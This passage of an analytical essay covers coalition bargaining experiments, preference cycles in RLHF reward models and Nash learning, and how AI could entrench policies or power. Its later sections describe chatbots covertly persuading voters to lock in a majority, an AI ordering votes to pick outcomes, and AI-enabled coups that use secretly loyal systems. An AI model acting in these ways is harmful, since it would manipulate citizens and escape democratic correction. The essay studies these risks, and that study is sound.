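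In other sessions, players could divide the 60 units in any whole numbers. One player rarely took most of the money, although the usual theory predicted that each proposer would take nearly everything. Many decisions divided it evenly among all three players. Battaglini and Palfrey found little sign that players cared about fairness. They think the players disliked large swings in their earnings, so a proposer might share the money widely to make the division harder to overturn. McGann expects governing parties to behave in roughly the same way.

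Communication can help or hurt the outsider. In *Durable coalitions and communication*, Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2017) also ran a game in which each division of 60 tokens became the starting point for the next. They compared groups that could not communicate, groups whose messages everyone could read, and groups whose members could message each other privately. They counted a division as universal if everyone got at least 10 tokens, as dictatorial if one person got at least 50, and as majoritarian otherwise. Baron and colleagues report similar results under a different set of definitions in their online appendix (2017).

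Public messages led to more universal coalitions and fewer majoritarian ones. Private messages had the opposite effect, probably because two players can agree to cut out the third more easily if the third cannot read their messages. Both kinds of message made coalitions more common and longer-lasting. The result counts against the view that instability protects losers, because preferences were equally unstable in all three conditions, yet the way players could communicate affected whether the third got a share.

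The timing of communication may also matter. Baranski and Haas (2022), in *The Timing of Communication and Retaliation in Bargaining*, found that written messages before a proposal moved players closer to the standard theoretical prediction, in which a proposer pays just enough people to win a majority and gives the others nothing.

Outsiders have better prospects when there is more than money to bargain over. In *Majoritarian Bargaining over Budgetary Divisions and Policy* (Baranski, Haas and Morton, 2020), players divided money and also chose a real political interest group to receive a donation. Players gave up some money to get their preferred donation, and those in the political minority benefited most from negotiating over both together. The political majority still had an advantage, as did whatever division was already in place. The bargaining looked different when Baranski and colleagues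 replaced the real groups with artificial policies and paid people to prefer one of them, which is a reason for caution about applying the simpler experiments to politics.

### Parties as lasting alliances

Legislators have the same reason as the players to turn a temporary majority into a lasting one. In his unpublished 1989 paper *Why Parties?*, the political scientist Thomas Schwartz used this to explain why parties exist. John Aldrich developed the idea in a 1995 book of the same name. They describe a party as a "long coalition" whose members agree to vote together on many issues instead of forming a new majority for each.

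In Kadane's example, a committee of three considers three proposals, each of which takes a dollar from a different member and gives the other two 30 cents each. If all three pass, every member loses 40 cents. Members 1 and 2 can instead form an alliance to pass only the proposal that takes money from member 3, so that they gain 30 cents each and member 3 loses a dollar.

| Result | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
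|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance: all three proposals pass | −40 cents | −40 cents | −40 cents |
| Members 1 and 2 stay allied | +30 cents | +30 cents | −$1.00 |
| Member 2 also helps member 3 take a dollar from member 1 | −70 cents | +60 cents | −70 cents |

Member 3 can tempt member 2 to break the agreement, since both would gain. But member 1 would then have no reason to protect member 2, and could join member 3 to pass the remaining proposal. All three members would again lose 40 cents. A party can prevent this by rewarding loyal members with committee seats, campaign money and nominations. Aldrich traces the first American parties to Congress in the 1790s, where Alexander Hamilton's supporters and then his opponents organised to win votes more reliably.

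In *Constructing "Us"* (1999), Kathleen Bawn argued that an ideology can hold such an alliance together by giving people a reason to support their partners on issues in which they have little stake themselves. A business owner with no interest in abortion may come to regard her allies' position on it as her own. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn and colleagues, 2012) applies a similar idea to interest groups and activists. In this account, they agree on a common programme and then nominate politicians who will carry it out. Most voters pay too little attention to stop the programme from departing somewhat from what the public wants.

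This is a problem for Dahl's view that rule by many minorities prevents rule by a single majority. Suppose a country has ten groups of equal size, each wanting one policy that slightly harms everyone else. If the groups bargain separately over each policy, every group might win sometimes. But six of them could form a party, adopt their own six policies and reject the other four. These six minorities would rule together, and if their alliance lasted, they would be a permanent majority. The country's variety would not prevent this, because the groups need to agree only to support one another.

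The four outsiders can try to win over two of the six. They may succeed if the alliance is weak or members think their partners take too much. Alliances differ in how tightly they bind their members. The Democrats held a majority in the US House of Representatives and organised it from 1955 to 1995, but southern Democrats often joined Republicans to defeat northern Democrats. In a parliament where leaders can end a rebel's career, a party with a majority can win on nearly every issue until the next election.

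Competition between two parties of similar size gives some outsiders, but not all, a chance to change sides. In *Uneasy Alliances* (1999), Paul Frymer argued that for long periods neither major American party wanted to compete for Black voters, because leaders feared losing more white voters than they would gain Black voters. Black Americans usually belonged to one party's coalition, but that party could neglect them because the other wasn't competing for their votes.

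## What AI training on human preferences does with a cycle

Two people can stop a cycle by staying loyal to each other and continuing to share the money. AI developers can also stop one unintentionally when they combine people's conflicting preferences into a single ranking.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text by training on large collections of writing. Most developers then adjust them through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to build a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

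If people broadly agree about what makes a good answer, the reward model's scores estimate that shared view. If they disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences, and so it works like a voting rule, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

### How choices become scores

The usual reward model relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r₁ and answer B has score r₂, the formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

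At the best fit, the formula predicts each answer's actual number of wins. So if people compare every pair equally often, answers with more wins get higher scores. The Borda count gives the same order, as Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed for RLHF in 2023.

Suppose 100 people rank three answers. 35 of them rank A first, then B, then C. Another 33 rank B, C, A, and the remaining 32 rank C, A, B. Then 67 prefer A to B, 68 prefer B to C, and 65 prefer C to A, which is a cycle. If everyone compares each pair once, the results are:

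| | Wins in 200 comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 + 35 = 102 | 0.027 |
| B | 33 + 68 = 101 | 0.013 |
| C | 65 + 32 = 97 | −0.040 |

A comes first, although 65 of the 100 people prefer C to A. With these scores, the formula predicts that about 52 percent prefer A to C, but only 35 percent do.

Better data would not help, because scores that matched all three majorities would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a set of scores can match every majority if and only if there is no cycle. Without a cycle, the majorities rank the answers from best to worst, and any scores in that order match every majority.

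### How scores become answers

A developer does not usually train the language model on the score alone. The developer also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, to keep it from changing too much. In theory, the best result under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score ÷ weight of the penalty). If the original model gave A, B and C equally often, training would change the proportions like this:

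| Weight of the penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A's lead is tiny, so the system gives A nearly every time only if the penalty is very small. Liu and colleagues say that the penalty is typically small in practice, and their theorems cover the limit as it approaches zero. In that limit, the 33 people who rank A last get their least favourite answer every time.

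Some developers first replace the vote on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority's choices as errors. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, each answer wins one contest, so all three get the same score and training does not change the proportions in which the model gives them. Those proportions depend on which answers were common in the text the model first learned from.

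### Changing the winner by adding a paraphrase

The scores also depend on which answers people get to compare. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of one answer, and people are evenly divided between the paraphrase and the original. With every pair compared equally often, the shares of comparisons won become:

| Answers compared | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 51.0% | 50.5% | 48.5% | A |
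| With a paraphrase of A | 50.7% | 44.7% | 54.0% | C |
| With a paraphrase of B | 56.3% | 50.3% | 43.0% | A |
| With a paraphrase of C | 45.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | B |

Adding a paraphrase of C helps B because B does well against C and is now compared with both versions. Any of the three answers can come first, depending on which one is paraphrased, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Whoever chooses the answers for comparison therefore has some of the power of an agenda setter, and may not realise it, since language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that are close to others. It requires deciding which answers count as close.

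### Keeping the cycle by choosing at random

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method that doesn't use scores. The developer trains a program to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another, then trains two language models against each other, each to produce answers that more people would prefer to the other's. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing how often it gives each answer.

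Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that this equilibrium is the same as a *maximal lottery*, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. The rule chooses an option at random, with the probabilities set so that no single option, or other lottery over the options, beats the random choice on average.

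In the example, A beats B by 34 percentage points (67 to 33), B beats C by 36, and C beats A by 30. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

| | Probability | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | B's margin over C |
| B | 0.30 | C's margin over A |
| C | 0.34 | A's margin over B |

Against a system that always gives A, the lottery gives B 30 percent of the time and loses by 34 points, and it gives C 34 percent of the time and wins by 30 points. These cancel out, so the lottery breaks even on average. It also breaks even against a system that always gives B or always gives C. Giving each answer a third of the time would be slightly worse, since it would lose to "always A" by an average of 1.3 points.

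This is an advantage over a system that always gives A, which 65 percent of people would vote to replace with one that always gives C. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but they also show that it randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning no single answer that beats all the others. If 51 percent of people rank the same answer first, every user gets that answer. A linguistic minority that loses to a united 60 percent on every question would still lose every time under Nash learning.

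### An experiment with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, by training copies of it to name a favourite colour. They made up the preferences. For each of 2,048 comparisons, a computer picked two colours and an imaginary person at random and recorded which colour that person chose.

One test used preferences without a cycle. Two people in five ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the other three ranked blue first, then red, then green. A majority put blue first, but red wins more individual comparisons, seven to blue's six for every five people, because everyone prefers red to green. The model trained by RLHF chose red nearly every time, while the model trained to imitate a maximal lottery chose blue. When green was removed, the RLHF model switched to blue. So even without a cycle, a reward model can score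 another option above the majority's first choice.

In another test, three equal groups had preferences that formed a cycle. The lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time. The RLHF model always gave green. Since the groups were equal, chance in the data or training must have decided that result.

The experiment confirms that the training methods do what the theory predicts in a very simple setting. It doesn't show how a large model behaves with real people's opinions and answers several paragraphs long. A's first place in the earlier example would also mean little in an experiment of this size. A leads B by only half a percentage point, and with 2,048 comparisons, chance typically shifts an answer's share of wins by more than one point.

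### What a random answer costs

Suppose a user asks a question once. If the system always gives A, the user has a 35 percent chance of getting their first choice and a 33 percent chance of getting their last. With the maximal lottery, both chances are about 33 percent. The lottery spreads disappointment across all three groups but doesn't reduce it.

It also makes the system less predictable. Two people who ask the same question may get different advice, and so may one person who asks it twice. That may be fine for a question about favourite colours, but not for a rule that everyone has to follow. A user who sees only one answer also doesn't learn that people disagree.

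Showing several answers would avoid some of these problems. In the example, if users see both A and B and choose between them, 68 percent get their first choice and nobody has to accept their last. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that a suitable system offering k answers can win a share k/(k + 1) of comparisons against any system that offers one, which is two-thirds with two answers and three-quarters with three. Drawing several answers from a Nash-trained system does not achieve this in general, because if there is a Condorcet winner, the system gives the same answer every time. Several answers are useful only if each user can choose separately, so they would not settle which budget a town should adopt.

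### How much satisfaction each method can lose

Comparisons record which answer people prefer, but not by how much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much worse off this missing information can leave people. They assume each person values each answer somewhere between 0 and 1. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any system could have achieved to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average value they could have had.

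People in the model sometimes choose the answer they value less, especially when the difference in value is small. A number β measures how closely their choices follow their values. When β is 5, a person who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99 percent of the time.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 5 percent of people value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 95 percent value X at 0 and every other answer at about 0.02. The larger group's preference is so weak that its choices are nearly random. With β at 5, X and every other answer each win almost exactly half of their comparisons, although X has about 2.5 times the average value of the others. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell X from the rest.

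When β is 5 and there are many possible answers, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves this minimum. Without a penalty, RLHF's worst case is above that minimum but at most about 6.4. With a penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially as β rises, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no limit.

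These results favour Nash learning, but they concern the worst case for a single request with unlimited data. The exponential result also requires the answers people compare to appear in very different proportions from those the original model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the proportions are the same. In more ordinary cases, RLHF can do as well or better. In the example with the cycle, suppose everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. Always giving A then has an average value of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the maximal lottery.

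### Why more answers make cycles more likely

A language model could give far more answers to a question than an election has candidates. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one cycle among the answers approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

Under impartial culture, three people have a 5.6 percent chance of a cycle over any three answers. Thirty answers can be split into ten groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43 percent. With 300 answers, it is more than 99 percent.

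Liu and colleagues extend the result to the *Luce model*, in which some answers are more popular than others. Each answer has a weight, and a person ranks the answers by repeatedly choosing one from those that remain, with probability proportional to the weights. The theorem requires the weights to stay between fixed limits, so people must prefer even the worst answer to the best one more than very rarely. This requirement probably fails for language models, because people would almost never prefer most of the possible replies to a question over the best one.

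The theorem also fixes the number of people while the number of answers grows, though *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mistakenly describes it as a result about growing numbers of people. The fixed number matters because, under the Luce model, the majority preferences of a whole population have no cycle. The share of the population that prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so a majority prefers whichever answer has the greater weight, and a reward model could represent these preferences perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel differs from the population by chance. They are real if only the panel's members count, but they are weak evidence that the public's preferences cycle.

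A cycle among hundreds of answers may not matter much either if one answer, the Condorcet winner, beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, but much more slowly. With three people, the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers make a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely.

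### Looking for cycles in real data

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often majority preferences cycle among answers to the same request. Measuring this would require many people to compare every pair in a set of answers, because with only one choice per pair, coin tosses would produce a cycle among three answers a quarter of the time.

The closest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 of its conversations, covering 20 models, and found a cycle among three of the weaker ones. Each pair of models had only about 170 conversations on average, and the votes concerned many different requests. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of 7,797 Arena votes, while their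 results against other models implied 60.3 percent. One score per model does not fit these votes well, but this is not a cycle, because the larger model still wins.

*Game Arena* (2026) shows that small samples can produce misleading cycles. It ranked eight AI models using 31,472 games of Werewolf, a party game about finding hidden enemies. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, but the full set contained none.

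Cycles are easier to find in the judgments of AI systems, which developers increasingly use in place of people's. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7 percent of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more inconsistency in language models' choices than random error could explain. These cycles occur within a single judge's choices rather than a majority's, so a cycle in training data may come from the judge and be no evidence about the public.

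Developers may also remove cycles before training. The method behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, looks for cycles among choices made by people and AI systems, then corrects or gives less weight to the choices that contradict a more trusted reward model. This makes sense if the cycles are errors. The choices did agree better with human judgment afterwards. But if the public's preferences really formed a cycle, the method could remove the evidence of it.

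*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with a model that represents a general ranking and cycles separately. It hypothesizes that human preferences contain both. Voters' preferences over parties rarely cycle, so cycles may also be rare among a few clearly different answers to a factual or practical question. They seem more likely where an answer combines positions on several issues, such as a proposed budget.

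### How long the ranking lasts

A developer who trained a system on the preferences of the 100 people in the example could truthfully report that A had the highest score. Users might take this to mean that most people prefer A, but any of the three answers could have come first. The system would then present one ranking as the majority's, even though the majority has no consistent ranking.

That ranking may not last. If the developer retrained the system with a new sample of people or another paraphrase, B or C might come first even if no one had changed their mind. Maura-Rivero and colleagues would like systems to keep updating as opinions change, but warn that sudden shifts could make the systems unstable or let hostile users exploit them.

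Whether the ranking changes also depends on who decides. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the choices may come from an unrepresentative group of contractors. The developer selects the contractors, picks the answers they compare, sets the penalty and decides when to retrain the system. In a legislature, the 65 percent who prefer C to A could vote to replace A with C if someone put C on the agenda. Users who prefer C can only wait for the developer to retrain the system, and they may not know that they are a majority unless the developer publishes the comparisons.

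## What an AI could entrench if no majority lasts

A reward model's ranking of answers lasts only until the developer retrains the system. An AI with authority over laws, budgets or police might keep a decision in place for much longer, even after the majority behind it had dissolved. An AI could therefore have something to entrench even if no majority is permanent.

### Four objects of entrenchment

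An AI could entrench a group's rule, a policy, a decision procedure or an agenda setter. The Ulster Unionists, as a group, governed Northern Ireland for half a century. The US Constitution entrenched a policy when it barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment that would have allowed an earlier ban. It also entrenches a decision procedure, the rule that gives every state two senators, which no amendment can take from a state without its consent. Iran's Guardian Council set the agenda by deciding who could run for president, and it kept that power while voters elected the reformist Mohammad Khatami in 1997, the hardliner Mahmoud Ahmadinejad in 2005 and the moderate Hassan Rouhani in 2013.

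A policy, a procedure or an agenda setter can stay the same even if different people make up the majority every year. A lasting majority could be necessary only for keeping a group in power, and only if that group is to keep ruling as a majority.

### A vote that never expires

Suppose a country votes 55 to 45 to ban gambling, and an AI system that runs the country's payments then blocks every bet for good. Nobody changes their mind, but each year 2 percent of voters die and the same number of young people replace them. Only 40 percent of these new voters support the ban. Support falls below half after about 20 years and reaches 42 percent after a century. For about 80 of those 100 years, the AI enforces the ban against the wishes of most voters.

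If the young had supported the ban as much as their elders did, a majority would never have come to oppose it. By the standard of majority rule, the AI does harm because the majority behind the ban would not have lasted. The AI could do this harm even if pluralists and social choice theorists are right that no permanent majority exists. If preferences cycle, the harm is immediate, because a majority would already prefer another option to whichever one the AI enforces.

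In a country where ten independent issues each split voters 60 to 40, no single group rules. If an AI froze the majority position on every issue, the average person would lose on four of them for life, and few people would win on nearly all of them. The positions that won on one day would bind every later electorate, including original voters who had since changed their minds.

Thomas Jefferson objected to something similar in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in less than 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after 19. Madison replied that property would be insecure if laws lapsed on a known date, and that later generations inherit the benefits of earlier decisions as well as the burdens. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends a narrower version of Jefferson's idea for AI, in which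 systems that a government introduces for an emergency shut down automatically unless someone renews them.

### Separate polls on every issue

An AI could avoid freezing policies by polling everyone on every issue each week, enforcing each result, and changing a policy whenever the majority changes. The procedure for setting policy would still be permanent.

In the earlier example of two independent 60 percent majorities, 36 percent of people win on both issues, 48 percent on one and 16 percent on neither. Three-quarters of those who win on only one issue care more about the one they lose. A party could therefore win by offering both minority positions as a package, but the AI never asks about packages.

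The 16 percent can still try to change people's minds, but they have nothing to trade, because each issue has its own poll and nobody needs their support on any other. The pluralists are still right that different majorities win on different issues and that no majority is permanent, but this no longer gives anyone a reason to bargain with the people who keep losing.

A defender of the polls could reply that the package deal might be worse overall. Suppose everyone cares *w* times as much about the first issue as the second, and gets *w* points for winning on the first and 1 point for winning on the second. For every 100 people, the separate polls produce 48w + 72 points, and the package of minority positions produces 52w + 28. The package does better only if w is more than 11. This is a good reply if the aim is to maximise total satisfaction, but it doesn't help the 16 people who get nothing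 every week.

They would have a chance in a poll where each person has two votes and may put both on one issue. Suppose people in the majority on only one issue put both votes on whichever issue they care about more, and everyone else puts one vote on each. On either issue, the majority position gets 36 votes from people in the majority on both issues and 12 from people in the majority on only one, or 48 in total. The minority position gets 16 from people in the minority on both and 36 from people in the majority on only one, or 52 in total. Both minority positions win without any negotiation.

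In practice, people might put their votes where they expect a close contest rather than where they care most, which makes the result less certain. But the poll's design determines whether outvoted people can combine, and someone has to choose that design before an AI can entrench it.

### The order of the questions

Suppose citizens make every decision themselves and the AI only chooses the order of the votes. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. The AI puts two of the options to a vote, then puts the winner against the third. The result depends on the order, and on whether people consider the second vote when they cast the first.

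| Order | Result if voters consider one vote at a time | Result if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, then the winner against C | C | B |
| B against C, then the winner against A | A | C |
| A against C, then the winner against B | B | A |

In the first row, A beats B and then loses to C. Voters who look ahead can see that A would lose to C and B would beat C, so their first vote is in effect a choice between C and B, and B wins. Whether or not voters look ahead, an AI that knows how they vote can get any result by choosing the order of the votes.

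Miller's theorem is about voters, so it doesn't cover an AI that sets the agenda. When majority preferences cycle, no citizen always wins, but such an AI can choose the outcome every time. The cycles that social choice theorists describe therefore count against a permanent majority but make it easier to entrench an agenda setter.

If one option beats every other in head-to-head votes, it wins whatever order the votes are taken in, provided the AI has to include it. Preference cycles are rare among parties and candidates, so the power to order the votes would matter less in elections than in decisions about budgets or packages of policies.

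Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that an agenda setter can benefit from leaving options out even when there is no cycle. Suppose a town spends $20 million a year on its schools, the middle voter wants $50 million, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own favourite. The agenda setter, who wants to spend as much as possible, offers a choice between the present budget and $79 million. The middle voter accepts because $79 million is $29 million from her favourite, while the present budget is $30 million from it. Everyone who wants more than she does also votes yes, so the proposal passes. A budget of $50 million would have beaten both, but it wasn't on the ballot. If the schools got nothing when a proposal failed, the agenda setter could pass a budget of $99 million.

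An AI might come to play this role without anyone formally assigning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that politicians may keep making the decisions but increasingly rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

### Persuasion that issue polls do not show

An AI could also prevent majorities from shifting. In the earlier example, the two issues are independent and each has a 60 percent majority. Miller's r, which measures how strongly winning on one issue correlates with winning on the other, is therefore zero. Suppose a popular chatbot learns people's views on the first issue and then talks to them about the second. Out of every 100 people, it persuades 15 who won only on the first issue to join the majority on the second, and 15 who were in that majority but lost on the first issue to leave it.

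| | Win on both | Win on the first only | Win on the second only | Lose on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| After | 51 | 9 | 9 | 31 |

Both issues still divide people 60 to 40, so a poll on either shows no change. But r has risen to 0.15, just above the 0.14 at which half of the people win on both issues, and the same 51 percent now win on both. Pollsters would notice only if they looked at how each person answered both questions.

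In this case, majorities differed from issue to issue before the AI acted and differ much less afterwards. Cycles also disappear, because more than half of the people now rank the package of majority positions first. This weakens the conclusion that no permanent majority exists, which the other three cases leave unaffected. But the case covers only two issues. To create a permanent majority, the AI would have to do the same on nearly every issue and keep people from drifting back.

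*Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who can pay to change public opinion, at a cost that falls as AI improves. When rival elites alternate in power, a divided public is easy for the next elite to win over, so the current one may prefer to build a cohesive majority that its rivals cannot break up. In the model, competition between elites can therefore encourage lock-in. But this is a theoretical model of incentives, so it doesn't establish how many opinions AI can change.

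### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Elected majorities have entrenched themselves without AI, and *When Should the Majority Rule?* (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2025) gives several examples. In Argentina, Juan Perón's party won 109 of the 158 seats in Congress in 1946, then used that majority to impeach three of the five Supreme Court justices and to make it a crime to "disrespect" the government. In Tanzania, the party that had led the country to independence used its majority to establish single-party rule.

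Hungary is the most useful recent case because we know how it ended. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic ally won about 53 percent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution on their own. As Levitsky and Ziblatt recount, Fidesz imposed a new constitution, packed the Constitutional Court, gerrymandered electoral districts, and rewrote the campaign and media laws to its advantage. The new constitution also required a two-thirds vote to change many important laws, including those on elections and the courts, so a later government with only an ordinary majority could not change them.

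| Election | Winner | Share of the party-list vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz and ally | 53% | 263 of 386 (68%) |
| 2014 | Fidesz and ally | 45% | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| 2018 | Fidesz and ally | 49% | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| 2022 | Fidesz and ally | 54% | 135 of 199 (68%) |
| 2026 | Tisza | about 54% | 141 of 199 (71%) |

In 2014 and 2018 more than half of the voters chose other parties, but Fidesz kept two-thirds of the seats. The new rules were only part of the reason. The opposition was also divided between the left and the far right, and any system with many single-member districts favours the largest party. Fidesz won a majority of the vote again in 2022, so most voters did not oppose it for all 16 years. But the 2014 and 2018 elections show that a party can lose its majority without losing power.

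Orbán lost power in the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. Péter Magyar, whom Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026) describes as a former Fidesz insider, had broken with him two years earlier and built up the Tisza party. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) puts turnout at nearly 80 percent. Near-final results in BTA's *Tisza Party Wins Hungary Election with Constitutional Majority* (2026) gave Tisza 53.65 percent of the list vote and Fidesz 37.76 percent. Late ballots brought Tisza to 141 seats, and Orbán conceded.

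Rules that exaggerate the winner's lead help whoever wins. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) reports that the research institute Political Capital found Tisza would have reached two-thirds even without "winner compensation", which gives the winning side in a district extra votes towards list seats. The Polish research institute OSW (2026) judged that the two-thirds majority allowed Tisza to overhaul Fidesz's institutions lawfully. With 120 seats instead of 141, Magyar could have formed a government but not rewritten the constitution. Even after his landslide, he had to ask the president, whom a Fidesz parliament had elected in 2024, to resign.

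Levitsky and Ziblatt recommend putting individual rights and the democratic process beyond the reach of temporary majorities, while letting those majorities decide elections and ordinary laws. One safeguard they suggest is requiring a two-thirds vote to change the basic rules. Hungary had a two-thirds requirement in 2010, but it failed because Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with 53 percent of the vote. The requirement then protected the rules Fidesz had written. Their alternative, requiring two successive parliaments to approve a change, might have worked better because Fidesz would have had to win another election before its constitution took effect.

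### Ruling with fewer people

Orbán's government depended on many people. Officials counted the votes that removed it, and the man who defeated it came from its own ranks. Much of the writing about AI and lasting power considers what could happen if rulers no longer needed so many people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive because they can pay their supporters without taxing the public. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise most of its revenue from AI companies' profits and automate much of its police and army. Elections might continue, but officials would lose much of their reason to care about the results, so it would hardly matter whether the majority was permanent or shifting.

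*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) is about small groups that seize power deliberately. Soldiers and civil servants can stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. The paper describes three ways round them: a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others use, or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. It adds, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that AI could help find legal weak points in constitutional safeguards. Fidesz exploited such weak points with human lawyers.

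*AGI and Lock-in*, an older paper by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022, considers how long such power might last. It observes that rulers die, successors want different things, and institutions slowly drift from their founders' aims. AI systems as capable as people could avoid these changes by keeping exact copies of themselves, checking the copies for errors, and consulting old versions about what the founders wanted. The paper concludes that an institution built on such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind it. This is a claim about what may be technically possible, and it assumes that AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them. It also applies to good institutions, such as one that guaranteed free elections.

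According to *PowerBench* (2026), Stead and Hobbs (2026) define extreme concentration of power as acquiring power, disempowering others, and entrenching the result. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe how a distribution of power can become locked in because the people who hold power shape the institutions that maintain it. *PowerBench* tests how much language models help users who want to shift power. It also notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping with illegitimate concentrations of power. This offers some protection, but only while Anthropic keeps the rule and its models follow it.

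Concentrated power does not have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. The example of the country with the gambling ban assumes an AI that nobody can switch off, without explaining how that came about.

### Allies who can leave

Rulers need allies, and allies can change sides, as Magyar did when he broke with Fidesz. The same can happen among the three people dividing money by majority vote, since any two of them can cut out the third. AI would not necessarily end this problem. If several people share control of a powerful system, each pair of them may be tempted to exclude the rest.

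The AI systems might also be unreliable allies. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments will struggle to control autonomous AI because it can move across borders, change unpredictably, and, unlike a person, break the law without fear of punishment. A government also can't inspire it to be loyal to the regime.

But an ally's departure weakens a ruler only if the ally takes away something the ruler needs. Magyar took voters, in a country where their votes still counted. A general who defects may take soldiers, but an engineer who quits an automated security service may take nothing if the system runs without him. If a small group with sole control of such a system splits, the split decides which members rule, and the public gains only if one side needs public support. Disloyal AI systems would also weaken a dictator, but the power he lost might pass to the systems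 or to whoever could control them.

### Rival systems and states

No single company or government controls AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through APIs, according to a 2025 estimate cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). The market is concentrated, but these three large companies compete, and other countries have their own developers. If one system refused to help an opposition party or hid an option from voters, people could turn to another. Foreign governments would also have reasons to resist a state that seemed likely to become too strong.

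But competition abroad may do little for people at home. North Korea has had powerful rivals since 1948, and the same family has ruled throughout. Competition among suppliers isn't complete protection either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined six surveillance and policing systems, including American licence-plate cameras and a Chinese platform for monitoring people in Xinjiang. It concluded that fragmented systems can support authoritarian practices, as centralised ones do, and that fragmentation helps them escape oversight. The study relied on public information about secretive systems, so its evidence has gaps.

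Rivals might also disappear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the view that the first actor with sufficiently powerful AI could neutralise its opponents and make its dominance permanent. This requires a very large lead, and it is uncertain whether anyone could gain one before the others reacted. An AI could enforce a gambling ban or choose the questions in a referendum without that lead if the national government let it.

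### Opinions that drift back

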